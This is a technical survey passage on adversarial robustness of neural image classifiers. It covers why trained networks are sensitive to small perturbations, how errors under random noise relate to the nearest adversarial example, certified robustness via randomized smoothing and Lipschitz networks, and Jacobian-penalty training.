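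Another network uses the weight vectors x/d and no biases. It gives the same outputs on the training examples, but each unit's input is exactly 0 on every example except its own, so any increase switches it on. An attack on a positive example can add 4/d times the sum of all the negative examples, a vector of length 2√2 (about 2.8) whatever d is. This raises the input of each of the d/2 negative units by 4/d, so together they lower the output by 2, from 1 to −1. The squared weights and biases of this fragile network add up to d + 1, compared with 2d + 4 for the robust one. Keeping the other units safely off requires biases, which add to the sum being minimised.

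The example shows only that smaller weights can mean less robustness, but the general theorem shows that training leads to such less robust networks. Suppose there are n training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to each other, with a fixed share in each class. Then, for every solution of the first-order conditions, adding or subtracting a single vector changes the class of every training example. This vector is proportional to the sum of the positive inputs minus the sum of the negative ones, and its length is at most a constant times √(d/n). If n is proportional to d, the length stays bounded as d grows, even though there is a network of width n or more that withstands perturbations of order √d. The result holds for any width and any initial weights, as long as the training loss goes to zero.

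The theoretical result applies only to small training sets, roughly up to √d examples if the inputs are random. Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments with random inputs and random labels, training on up to d^1.5 examples with d between 100 and 1,000. Steps far shorter than √d in the predicted direction still flipped every example close to the margin, and these examples made up at least 92% of the training set. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. However, they trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, much longer than is usual in practice, and random labels give the network no pattern to generalise.

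*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new examples. The data form q clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. Given about q ln²d training examples, every solution of the first-order conditions classifies new examples correctly with high probability. But for each solution, a single vector built from the cluster centres, with length at most a constant times √(d/q), changes the class of almost any new example. A robust network also exists for these data, with its boundary more than √d/8 from the examples.

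The difference in sensitivity comes from how many clusters influence the output near a given example. In the robust network, each unit responds to one cluster and a negative bias keeps it off elsewhere, so the gradient at an example points along a single centre and has length 4/√d. A linear classifier whose weights are 1/d times the sum of the positive centres minus the negative ones outputs about ±1 at each centre, but its gradient combines all q centres and has length √(q/d). Frei and colleagues prove that the trained ReLU networks, though nonlinear, are also sensitive to all q directions at once.

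Neither the data nor a lack of parameters can be the cause in this setting. If the clusters are tight, classifying each new example by its nearest training example is accurate and robust. Bubeck and others have proved that fitting data smoothly can require many parameters, but the results of Frei and colleagues hold at any width, so having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness.

The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet at realistic input sizes. For an ImageNet-sized input, perpendicular cluster centres and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate, they allow at most eight clusters. With a standard deviation of 1, they allow none, so the theorem is best read as a result about very large input dimension d. The activation function may also matter. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) argues that gradient flow on similar data reaches a robust network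 if the ReLU units are replaced by a variant called pReLU, with parameter p of at least 2. This argument rests partly on a conjecture about where training ends.

### Sensitive directions as useful signal

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that high sensitivity results from learning the data well, whereas the accounts so far treat it as a flaw of the network. According to them, standard image datasets contain "non-robust features", patterns that reliably predict the class but that people cannot interpret and small perturbations can change. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them.

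The main evidence from Ilyas and colleagues is an experiment that *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) both describe. They perturbed training images so that an ordinary network assigned them to a target class, then relabelled each image with its target. For example, a slightly altered photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat". In one version they chose the targets at random, so that only the perturbation carried information about the label. In another, the visible content of each image predicted its new label during training, but would point to the wrong class on ordinary images. New networks trained on these apparently mislabelled images still learned to classify ordinary images. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

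The experiment shows that many adversarial perturbations carry such information, but not that all do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights instead of using predictive features.

The predictive-features account fits well with the theorems of Frei and colleagues. The vector that fools their trained networks is proportional to the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones. They prove that the sign of an input's dot product with this vector gives the correct class with high probability. A perturbation of length about √(d/q) can reverse that prediction, so the vector is a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The feature is available because of the data, and the network relies on it even when a robust alternative exists because of the preference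 for small weights. Montanari and Wu likewise note that non-robust features are compatible with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are locally close to linear.

### Evidence that separates the accounts

The accounts predict different results for two tests. One is to transfer a perturbation to another network that started from different random weights. The other is the relabelling experiment.

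| Account | What determines the sensitive direction | Transfers to a separately initialised network? | Do relabelled images teach the real classes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | the initial weights | no | no |
| Directions the data never use | the initial weights in those directions | no | no |
| Preference for small weights | the training examples and their labels | yes | yes |
| Predictive features | patterns in the data | yes, if the other network uses the same patterns | yes |

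Both tests have given positive results. New networks trained on the relabelled images learned the real classes, and the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues transferred from one network to others. Leftover random weights cannot easily explain either result, so much of the sensitivity of ordinary image classifiers must depend on the data. But neither test rules out further sensitive directions from leftover weights, because an attack needs only one direction that works.

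Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, provide the best evidence for directions outside the data. They built a dataset of 60-by-60-pixel images of curves, where the task is to tell whether a curve crosses itself. A known program generates each image from a short list of numbers and computes its correct label, so they could produce unlimited data and attack the numbers instead of the pixels. Every image produced this way is valid.

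A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million images, none repeated, reached 98.75% accuracy. An estimated 53% of the images it misclassified lay very close to the true boundary between the classes, compared with 6% of all images. Pixel perturbations of Euclidean length 0.15, which are very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. Attacks on the numbers underlying the images, with the correct label recomputed after each attack, never reduced it below 94.8% at any of the nine strengths tested. The two kinds of attack use different units, so their sizes are not directly comparable, but the large gap still shows that a huge, perfectly labelled training set does not prevent adversarial examples.

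Training on images with added Gaussian noise cut adversarial errors about as much as restricting the attack to valid images did. This fits the account of Melamed and colleagues, because noise makes the training data vary in every direction, so no weights stay at their initial values.

But a perturbation can leave the set of valid images and still act on a predictive feature. Suppose a network has learned that a certain faint combination of pixels is slightly larger in images of crossing curves. An attacker who adds it directly produces an image that the program could never generate, and the network responds because the combination was informative on valid images. So finding that adversarial images lie outside the data does not show whether leftover weights or predictive features are responsible. Repeating the relabelling experiment on these curves would help distinguish the two explanations.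 If a new network trained on the relabelled images could not recognise ordinary crossing curves, the perturbations would mostly reflect the weights of the attacked network. Kindermans and Staats did not report this test.

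## What do errors under random noise say about the nearest adversarial example?

Finding the adversarial example nearest to an image takes a search that can fail. Measuring the error rate under random noise takes only noisy copies and a count. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that the count already gives a good estimate of how far away the nearest adversarial example is. (Many papers cite the work as Gilmer and colleagues, because the published version puts Gilmer first.)

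Ford and colleagues describe a classifier by its error set, which contains every input it gets wrong. Noise tests measure how often random noise moves an input into this set, and attacks measure the distance from the input to the nearest point in the set. They assume that a noisy image keeps the label of the clean one, so a changed prediction always counts as an error.

### From an error rate to a distance

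Suppose a network classifies an image correctly and its decision boundary is a flat surface at distance r from the image. Every point beyond the surface is an error, so the error set is a half-space. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each coordinate, only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the image across it. This component is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, however many dimensions the image has, because the noise is equally strong in all directions.

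Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below z. The noise causes an error when its component towards the boundary exceeds r, which happens with probability Φ(−r/s). Solving for r gives the half-space formula:

distance to the nearest error = −s × Φ⁻¹(error rate).

The inverse function Φ⁻¹ takes a fraction of draws and gives the value below which that fraction falls. It is negative for error rates below one half, so the distance is positive.

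Ford and colleagues consider a linear model with a 1% error rate under noise at s = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The dimension d affects only the length of the noise, which is about s√d. With three inputs, typical noise has length 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error. On a CIFAR-10 image it has length 5.54, about 24 times that distance. This agrees with the √d rule, by which noise with s equal to r is √d times as long as the shortest adversarial step and changes the class 16% of the time.

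The next table applies the formula to other error rates, again for s = 0.1 and a CIFAR-10 image.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.79 | 7 |

The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the error rate under noise falls. Cutting the error rate from 10% to one in a million increases the distance less than fourfold. For the nearest error to be as far away as typical noise, the error rate would have to be around 10⁻⁶⁶⁹. A network can therefore make almost no errors under noise and still have an adversarial example close by.

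The number of samples also limits the distance to the boundary that a tester can establish. If a network correctly classifies 1,000 noisy copies of an image, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 0.3%. At s = 0.1, this means that a flat boundary is at least 0.27 away.

The formula also needs the error rate at a single image. An average of 1% over a test set could mean that the network always fails on 1% of the images and never on the others. Ford and colleagues checked this for a CIFAR-10 network that they trained and tested on noise of 0.1. About 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 0.1%, so the errors did not come from just a few images.

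### How well the formula fits trained networks

For each test image, Ford and colleagues looked for the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. If the decision boundary is flat, the distance from the image to the nearest error is 2.33 times that noise level.

They tested three CIFAR-10 networks, which had ordinary training, adversarial training and training on noisy images. For ImageNet, they used Inception v3 with ordinary training and with training on noisy images. They plotted the medians of groups of 50 images, and most points lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated most. Its nearest errors were farther from the image than its error rate under noise implied.

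The agreement is looser than such a plot suggests. The attack gives only an upper limit on the distance, and the medians don't show how much individual images deviate. The formula also underestimates the distance when there are several rival classes. Suppose ten rival classes have flat boundaries at the same distance, in perpendicular directions, and 0.1% of the noisy copies cross each one. The total error rate is about 1%, so the formula gives a distance of 2.33 × s, but each boundary is 3.09 × s away.

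Ford and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices through the input space. One slice contains a photograph of a panda, a noisy copy that the ImageNet network misclassifies, and an adversarial example. At s = 0.08, the noise has length about 31, and the network labels 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula gives a distance of 0.246 from the photograph to the nearest image with that label, and a targeted attack found one at a distance of 0.189.

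However, the error rate for one class predicts only the distance to that class. An attack that could choose any class found an image classified as "indri" (a kind of lemur) at a distance of only 0.024. If the indri region were also a half-space, 38% of the noisy copies would fall into it. So either the network very often classifies the noisy panda as an indri, or the indri region is much smaller than a half-space.

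In an appendix, Ford and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 image whose errors under random noise share a direction. At s = 0.05, the network misclassified about 1.7% of the noisy copies, which gives a predicted distance of 0.106 to the nearest error, and the attack found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues averaged a large number of the misclassified copies. The average was also misclassified, although it lay only 0.33 from the clean image, compared with about 2.8 for a single noisy copy.

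The half-space picture explains this, because the noise in every misclassified copy has a component of at least r towards the boundary, while its components in all other directions are random and average out. Someone without access to the gradient could therefore estimate the adversarial direction from the misclassified copies alone.

### A bound that holds for any boundary

Part of the argument does not depend on a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, concerns any set that a Gaussian draw hits with a given probability below one half. It bounds the median distance from such a draw to the set:

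median distance ≤ −s × Φ⁻¹(probability of hitting the set).

Equality holds when the error set is a half-space. Among all error sets with the same error rate, a half-space keeps the errors furthest from typical noisy images. With any other shape, such as many small pockets, more of the noisy images are close to an error.

For any classifier with a 1% error rate at s = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.23 of an error. Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacked them all. For all five networks, the median distance to an error was already close to the maximum that the inequality allows. Making the noisy images much more robust therefore requires fewer errors in noise. For the median noisy copy to be 0.5 away from an error at s = 0.1, a network can make at most about 3 errors in 10 million.

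The inequality bounds how far noisy copies are from an error, but not how far the clean image is. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier could be right at every point within 5.71 of an image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with s = 0.1 has a length very close to 5.54, and about 1% of the draws are longer than 5.71. Half of the noisy copies lie within 0.17 of an error, which satisfies the inequality. But the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, 25 times the distance that the half-space formula gives.

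No known network behaves like this on photographs, but we can learn that only by measuring. The claim that errors under random noise imply that clean images have adversarial examples therefore depends on decision boundaries being nearly flat, as Ford and colleagues found in their slices and distance tests.

### Training on noise and training on attacks

If errors under random noise and adversarial examples are linked, training against one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues trained networks on noisy images, drawing each image's noise level from between zero and a fixed maximum. Both this noise training and adversarial training raised the noise level that a network could tolerate and increased the distance to the nearest error. Noise training improved noise tolerance more, while adversarial training increased the distance more.

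Noise training gave only moderate protection against attacks, probably because networks do not generalise well enough. By the formula, errors in noise must fall almost to zero before the boundary moves far. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noise of 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

Training with noise can work much better when there is enough data. On the huge synthetic dataset of curves that Kindermans and Staats used, adding noise of 0.08 to the training images raised accuracy under attacks of length 0.15 from 13% to 93%. If the boundary is flat, it lies more than 0.15 from an image once the network misclassifies fewer than 3% of the noisy copies, which is achievable on clean synthetic data. On images with twice as many pixels per side, accuracy was 88.52% under attacks of length 0.30, which change each pixel by about as much as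 attacks of length 0.15 do on the smaller images. Kindermans and Staats expect the method to need more data as the dimension grows.

Ford and colleagues also tested the networks on a benchmark of image corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and reduced contrast, each at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise up to 0.1 | Noise up to 0.4 |
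|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the benchmark | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 74.7 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 84.6 |
| Pixelation | 74.0 | 85.3 | 89.0 | 81.2 |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| Low contrast, most severe | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 | 18.0 |

Adversarial training uses no random noise, yet it raised accuracy on shot noise by more than 20 percentage points, as the link between noise errors and nearby adversarial examples predicts. However, accuracy on fog and low-contrast images fell for every network trained on noise or adversarial examples. On ImageNet, noise training raised average accuracy across the tested corruptions from 45.0% to 52.6%, but lowered accuracy in the most severe fog from 51.0% to 39.6%.

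Ford and colleagues leave the reason open. A network trained to ignore faint patterns, which noise would drown out, may also miss an object that fog has made faint. Fog and low contrast also change the input by a large amount in particular directions, so a network can become less sensitive in both the average and the worst case and still do worse in fog.

Testing in noise can also expose defences that only appear to work. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels, and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Other researchers had already shown that these defences block attacks by making gradients useless, as defensive distillation does, without moving the boundary. Counting errors in noise needs no gradients, so making them useless cannot distort the result.

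### An MNIST network that breaks the link

Ford and colleagues report one clear counterexample, an adversarially trained MNIST network from Madry and colleagues. It resists small changes to every pixel much better than an ordinary network, but in Gaussian noise with s = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for the ordinary network. With pepper noise, which overwrites randomly chosen pixels, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%. On clean images they were nearly equal, at 98.4% and 99.2%.

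The network seems to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white, as nearly all MNIST pixels already are. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 has no effect, whichever signs an attacker chooses. But Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3 pushes a pixel across the threshold 4.8% of the time, flipping about 37 of the 784 pixels.

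The output of such a network stays constant under small changes and then jumps, so its error set looks nothing like a half-space. The counterexample also depends on how we measure the size of a change. The network resists attacks that limit the change to each pixel, whereas the half-space formula uses Euclidean length. Ford and colleagues conclude that a defence can overfit to one measure and recommend testing defences on other kinds of corruption too.

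### Turning the formula into a guarantee

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses the same arithmetic to build a classifier with a proven level of robustness. The method turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f is most likely to return when Gaussian noise with standard deviation s is added to the input. In practice, this means running f on many noisy copies of the image and taking the most common class.

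Suppose f returns its most frequent class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same class for every input closer than

R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

This is the certified radius. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.1, it is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28) = 0.53. If only pA is known, pB could be as high as 1 − pA, and the radius becomes s × Φ⁻¹(pA), or 0.42 here. This is the half-space formula with 1 − pA as the error rate. A base classifier that returns one class for 99% of noisy copies at s = 0.1 therefore has a certified radius of 0.23, as in Ford and colleagues' example.

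The proof for the two-class case needs no assumption about f:

1. Fix a perturbation δ. All that is known about f is that it returns class A for a share pA of the noisy copies of x.
2. Look for the classifier that meets this condition but returns A as rarely as possible for noisy copies of x + δ. It should keep A at the points that are likely under noise around x and comparatively unlikely under noise around x + δ.
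3. For two Gaussians with the same spread, the ratio of these likelihoods depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
4. For this classifier, the probability of A around x + δ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/s), where |δ| is the length of δ. It stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than s × Φ⁻¹(pA).

The flat boundary that Ford and colleagues had to assume is thus the worst case among base classifiers here. The two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any longer perturbation some classifier with the same probabilities changes its answer.

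Smoothing also limits worst-case sensitivity directly. By a more general result that Cohen and colleagues cite, applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of a class gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s. With s = 0.5, this function can change by at most 2 per unit of input distance, whatever the base network's Lipschitz constant.

### What the guarantee costs

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most frequent class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the network assigns 99,000 of the 100,000 copies to that class at s = 0.25, the lower limit is about 0.989 and the certified radius is 0.57. If pA were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 0.58.

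Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8 × s. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single GPU, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Predicting a class without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds, because 100 copies are usually enough.

The base network also has to classify noisy images well, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with the same level of noise. More noise makes larger radii possible but destroys more of the image, so the clean accuracy of the smoothed ImageNet classifier fell from 67% at s = 0.25 to 44% at s = 1. People can still recognise high-resolution images under more noise than low-resolution ones, which partly makes up for the dimension not appearing in the formula.

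### The guarantee does not cover the original network

The certified radius applies to the smoothed classifier g, and the base classifier f can still have adversarial examples well inside it. In the CIFAR-10 example with s = 0.1 and a certified radius of 0.23, we could change f to return a wrong class everywhere within 0.01 of the image. f would then misclassify the image itself, but noise of length 5.54 practically never lands in this ball, so pA, g and the certificate would stay the same.

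Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier does not change its predictions, and that the certified radius equals the true distance to its boundary. The closer a real network is to linear, the better its error rate under noise predicts its distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is the relationship Ford and colleagues measured. If a network has curved boundaries or small pockets of error, the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier's vote, not the base network's prediction on a single image.

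The certificate also guarantees only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues point out, a model that is confidently wrong at an input can be certified to stay wrong throughout the surrounding region. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the fraction of test images that a model both classifies correctly and certifies to at least that radius.

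### Certified accuracy by 2026

Smoothing was the first method to give certificates on full-size ImageNet photographs. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 sampled test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. A perturbation of length 1 could change ten pixel values by 80 on a scale of 0 to 255, or 1,000 values by 8.

Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit are the main alternative. They need no noise, and their certificate comes from the margin in a single forward pass. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to models with one to two billion parameters and compared them with BRONet, a 2025 network of the same family with 86 million parameters. The LipNeXt models are built mostly from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of their input.

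| ImageNet classifier | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing (2019) | 0.5 | 67% | 49% | holds with 99.9% confidence per image |
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing (2019) | 1 | 57% | 37% | holds with 99.9% confidence per image |
| BRONet (2025), with generated training images | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% | certain |
| Hu and colleagues, 2 billion parameters (2026) | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | certain |
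| Hu and colleagues, 2 billion parameters (2026) | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | certain |

The smoothed classifier of 2019 still has the higher certified accuracy. It reaches 49% at radius 0.5, and therefore at least 49% at radius 0.14, since every image certified to the larger radius is also certified to the smaller one. That figure comes from only 500 images, but its standard error of about 2 points is too small to explain the gap. The Lipschitz networks avoid smoothing's need for 100,000 noisy copies per image and its small chance of a false certificate.

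On CIFAR-10, the largest model by Hu and colleagues, trained partly on generated images, reached 92.7% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 81.7% at radius 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. Even this model had no correct, certified answer for 44% of the images at radius 0.42, which is a small fraction of the length of barely visible static.

Other recent work tries to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, then uses held-out images to adjust the predictions so that the certified radii are valid with high probability. Such adjustments normally guarantee that a certain fraction of the radii are valid across images like the held-out ones. This is a weaker guarantee than a separate statistical test gives for each image.

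*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that passes the noise through a local linear approximation of the network. It reports a speed-up of nearly ten times and a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% at radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. These radii limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so the figures are not comparable with those for Euclidean radii, which allow more perturbations at the same radius. The certified accuracies also appear to depend on the linear approximation being accurate at the scale of the noise, which the theorem of Cohen and colleagues does not assume.

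## Does training against one kind of sensitivity reduce the other?

The two norms of the logit Jacobian differ by at most a factor of √k at any image, so a training method that greatly reduces one also reduces the other. Whether the network also becomes robust depends on how much the method reduces these norms and on whether the decision boundary moves away from the images.

### Training noise as a penalty on the Jacobian

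The simplest way to reduce average-case sensitivity is to add random noise to the training images and keep their labels. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995), Christopher Bishop showed that small noise of this kind acts like a penalty on the Jacobian. His result is for the squared loss, the squared length of the difference between the output f(x) and a target t.

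Let e = f(x) − t be the error on the clean input, and let Δ be Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance s² in each coordinate. To second order, the noise changes output i by the i-th entry of JΔ plus ½ΔᵀHᵢΔ, where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of output i. Squaring the noisy error and averaging over the noise gives four terms:

1. The clean loss stays as it is.
2. The product of e and JΔ averages to zero, because the noise has mean zero.
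3. The squared length of JΔ averages to s² times the squared Frobenius norm, as in the derivation of average-case sensitivity.
4. The product of e and the second-order change averages to s² times the sum of eᵢ × trace(Hᵢ) over the outputs. The trace of Hᵢ adds up the second derivatives of output i along each input coordinate.

The remaining terms are of order s⁴ or smaller, so

average noisy loss ≈ clean loss + s² × (Frobenius norm)² + s² × (sum of eᵢ × trace(Hᵢ)).

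Bishop drops the last term because a flexible network trained on plenty of data outputs the average target at each input, so the errors there average to zero. The term also vanishes if the network fits every training target exactly. It can matter early in training or in a network too small for its task. Take f(x) = x² at x = 1, where the first and second derivatives are both 2. The average noisy loss is e² + 4s² + 2es² + 3s⁴. If the output is 2 below its target, the two s² terms cancel, and the noise adds a penalty of only 3s⁴.

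A ReLU network is linear within each region, so all its curvature is at the kinks between regions. The expansion doesn't capture this curvature, so it is accurate for these networks only if the noise is short enough to stay within one region. Noise with s = 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image has length about 5.5 and normally crosses many kinks.

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, for which the same steps give a different penalty: ½s² times the trace of F(x) = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, the matrix that measures how fast the predicted probabilities change. This penalty is nearly zero when the network is confident. In the earlier two-class example, with a margin of 10 and a boundary half a unit away, noise with s = 0.1 adds about 0.00009 to the loss. A direct penalty on the logit Jacobian with weight s² would add at least 2.

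### Why noise of the same length protects so little

If the loss is the squared change in the output, then to first order the loss from the worst step of a given length equals the loss from random noise of that length times the square of the worst-to-average ratio. For the logits of a CIFAR-10 network, the loss from the worst step is about 300 to 3,072 times as large.

Noise would have to be 18 to 55 times as long as the attack to have the same effect. For attacks of length 0.5, that means a standard deviation between 0.16 and 0.5 in every pixel value. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 obscures most of the image, and the small-noise approximation fails well before that level.

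Robey and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with uniform random noise of up to 8/255 added to each pixel value. The network classified 1.08% of test images correctly under an iterative attack with the same limit, compared with 1.25% for ordinary training. Ford and colleagues found that noise much larger than the attack gives more protection, but the network must then learn from badly degraded images.

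### Penalising the Jacobian directly

A penalty on the Frobenius norm avoids this trade-off, because its weight can be large while the images stay clean. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, trained small convolutional networks in the ordinary way and then continued training with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian. Applying the penalty from the start gave lower accuracy. Their justification is that, to first order, the shortest step that changes the class has a length of at least

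margin / (√2 × Frobenius norm).

They measured this length with DeepFool, an attack that treats the nearby decision boundaries as flat, steps to the nearest one and repeats until the class changes. The table gives the average length as a percentage of the length of the image.

| Training | MNIST: clean accuracy | MNIST: attack length | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
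| Ordinary | 99.08% | 20.7% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 99.03% | 22.4% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 29.0% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Frobenius penalty | 98.44% | 34.2% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Frobenius penalty and adversarial | 98.00% | 36.3% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

The Frobenius penalty nearly tripled the attack length on CIFAR-10 without lowering clean accuracy. It also gave the best accuracy against the fast gradient sign method on both datasets. Against an attack that changes one pixel at a time, it was best on CIFAR-10 but did worse on MNIST than a penalty on the gradient of the loss. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute the weaker MNIST result to a mismatch: the penalty is Euclidean, while the attack is measured by the number of pixels it changes.

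The adversarial training in this comparison is a weak baseline because it used only one-step attacks. The comparison with the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which sums the squared differences between the gradients of every pair of logits, is also hard to interpret. If the gradients of all k logits add up to zero, this sum equals 2k times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, so the two penalties differ only by a constant factor. The gap in the table may come from how heavily each was weighted.

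Hoffman and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the penalty enough to use it on ImageNet. Computing the norm exactly takes one backward pass for each of the k logits. They instead draw a random unit vector v in logit space and compute the gradient of v·f(x) with respect to the image in a single backward pass. Each squared coordinate of v averages 1/k, so k times the squared length of this gradient equals the squared Frobenius norm on average. The errors largely cancel over a batch of images, and one random direction per image gave almost the same results as the exact calculation.

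The weight of the penalty was chosen using clean accuracy and accuracy under random noise, so the experiments test whether training for the average case helps in the worst case. On MNIST, the penalised network was more accurate than the others under random noise, projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the gains under noise and the Carlini–Wagner attack remained.

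The same penalty on ImageNet improved accuracy under attack but did not visibly change accuracy under random noise. Hoffman and colleagues suspect that the network was already robust to noise. The half-space formula makes this plausible. If the boundary is four noise standard deviations away, only about 3 noisy copies in 100,000 cross it, so the improvement from doubling the distance would be too small to see on a plot.

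### Why the norm falls further than robustness rises

The penalty reduces the Jacobian norm far more than it moves the decision boundary. In experiments by Hoffman and colleagues, the average norm on test images fell about 30-fold, from 32.9 to 1.1 on MNIST and from 115.1 to 4.0 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed from 98.9% to 99.0% on MNIST and from 76.8% to 75.4% on CIFAR-10. But they report that the distance at which an image is misclassified typically only doubles before clean accuracy drops noticeably. In experiments by Jakubovitz and Giryes on MNIST, the norm fell 4.4-fold while attack length increased 1.7-fold.

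A likely reason is that a network can reduce the penalty partly by shrinking all its logits, which lowers the norm and the margin together and leaves the boundary where it was. The cross-entropy loss limits this but does not prevent it, since small logits mean low confidence. Accuracy and the norm can also rise together. On CIFAR-10, dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised clean accuracy to 80.7% and the norm to 184.2.

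The Frobenius penalty can also favour a network with higher worst-case sensitivity. A Jacobian with singular values 5 and 0 has a squared Frobenius norm of 25, and one with singular values 4 and 4 has a squared Frobenius norm of 32. The penalty is therefore lower for the first, although its worst-case sensitivity is higher. A penalty on the squared spectral norm alone would be 25 for the first and 16 for the second. The possible increase in worst-case sensitivity is limited, since σ1 can vary only by a factor of √k at a fixed Frobenius norm.

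The penalty also acts only at the training images, while an attack moves away from them. Jakubovitz and Giryes measured the average norm on MNIST at the original images and at the perturbed images that DeepFool generated.

| Training | Norm at the images | Norm at the perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.188 |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| Frobenius penalty | 0.032 | 0.055 |

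With the penalty, the norm rose by 75% from the original image to the perturbed one, but stayed well below that of the other networks. Adversarial training reduced the norm only at the perturbed images, so measuring sensitivity at clean images alone would have missed its effect. However, penalising the norm at perturbed images, or at the points where it was largest, gave worse results than penalising it at the originals. Jakubovitz and Giryes do not establish why. The spectral penalty of Roth and colleagues also acts only at training images and matched iterative adversarial training, so this limitation need not be serious.

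### A sliding scale between average and worst

Noise training minimises the average loss over perturbations, while adversarial training minimises the largest loss. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) place both on one scale in *Robustness between the worst and average case*. For a number q of at least 1, they raise the loss at each perturbation to the power q, average over random perturbations, and take the q-th root. The result equals the average loss when q = 1 and approaches the maximum as q grows.

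The value of q sets how rare a harmful perturbation can be and still noticeably affect the measure. If the loss is 10 for one perturbation in 1,000 and 0.1 for the rest, the measure is 0.11 at q = 1, 5.0 at q = 10 and 9.3 at q = 100. If only one perturbation in 10¹⁰⁰ has the high loss, the measure stays at 0.1 for q = 10, and reaches 1.0 at q = 100 and 7.9 at q = 1,000. Adversarial perturbations of images are extremely rare among random ones, so only a very large q brings the measure near the worst case.

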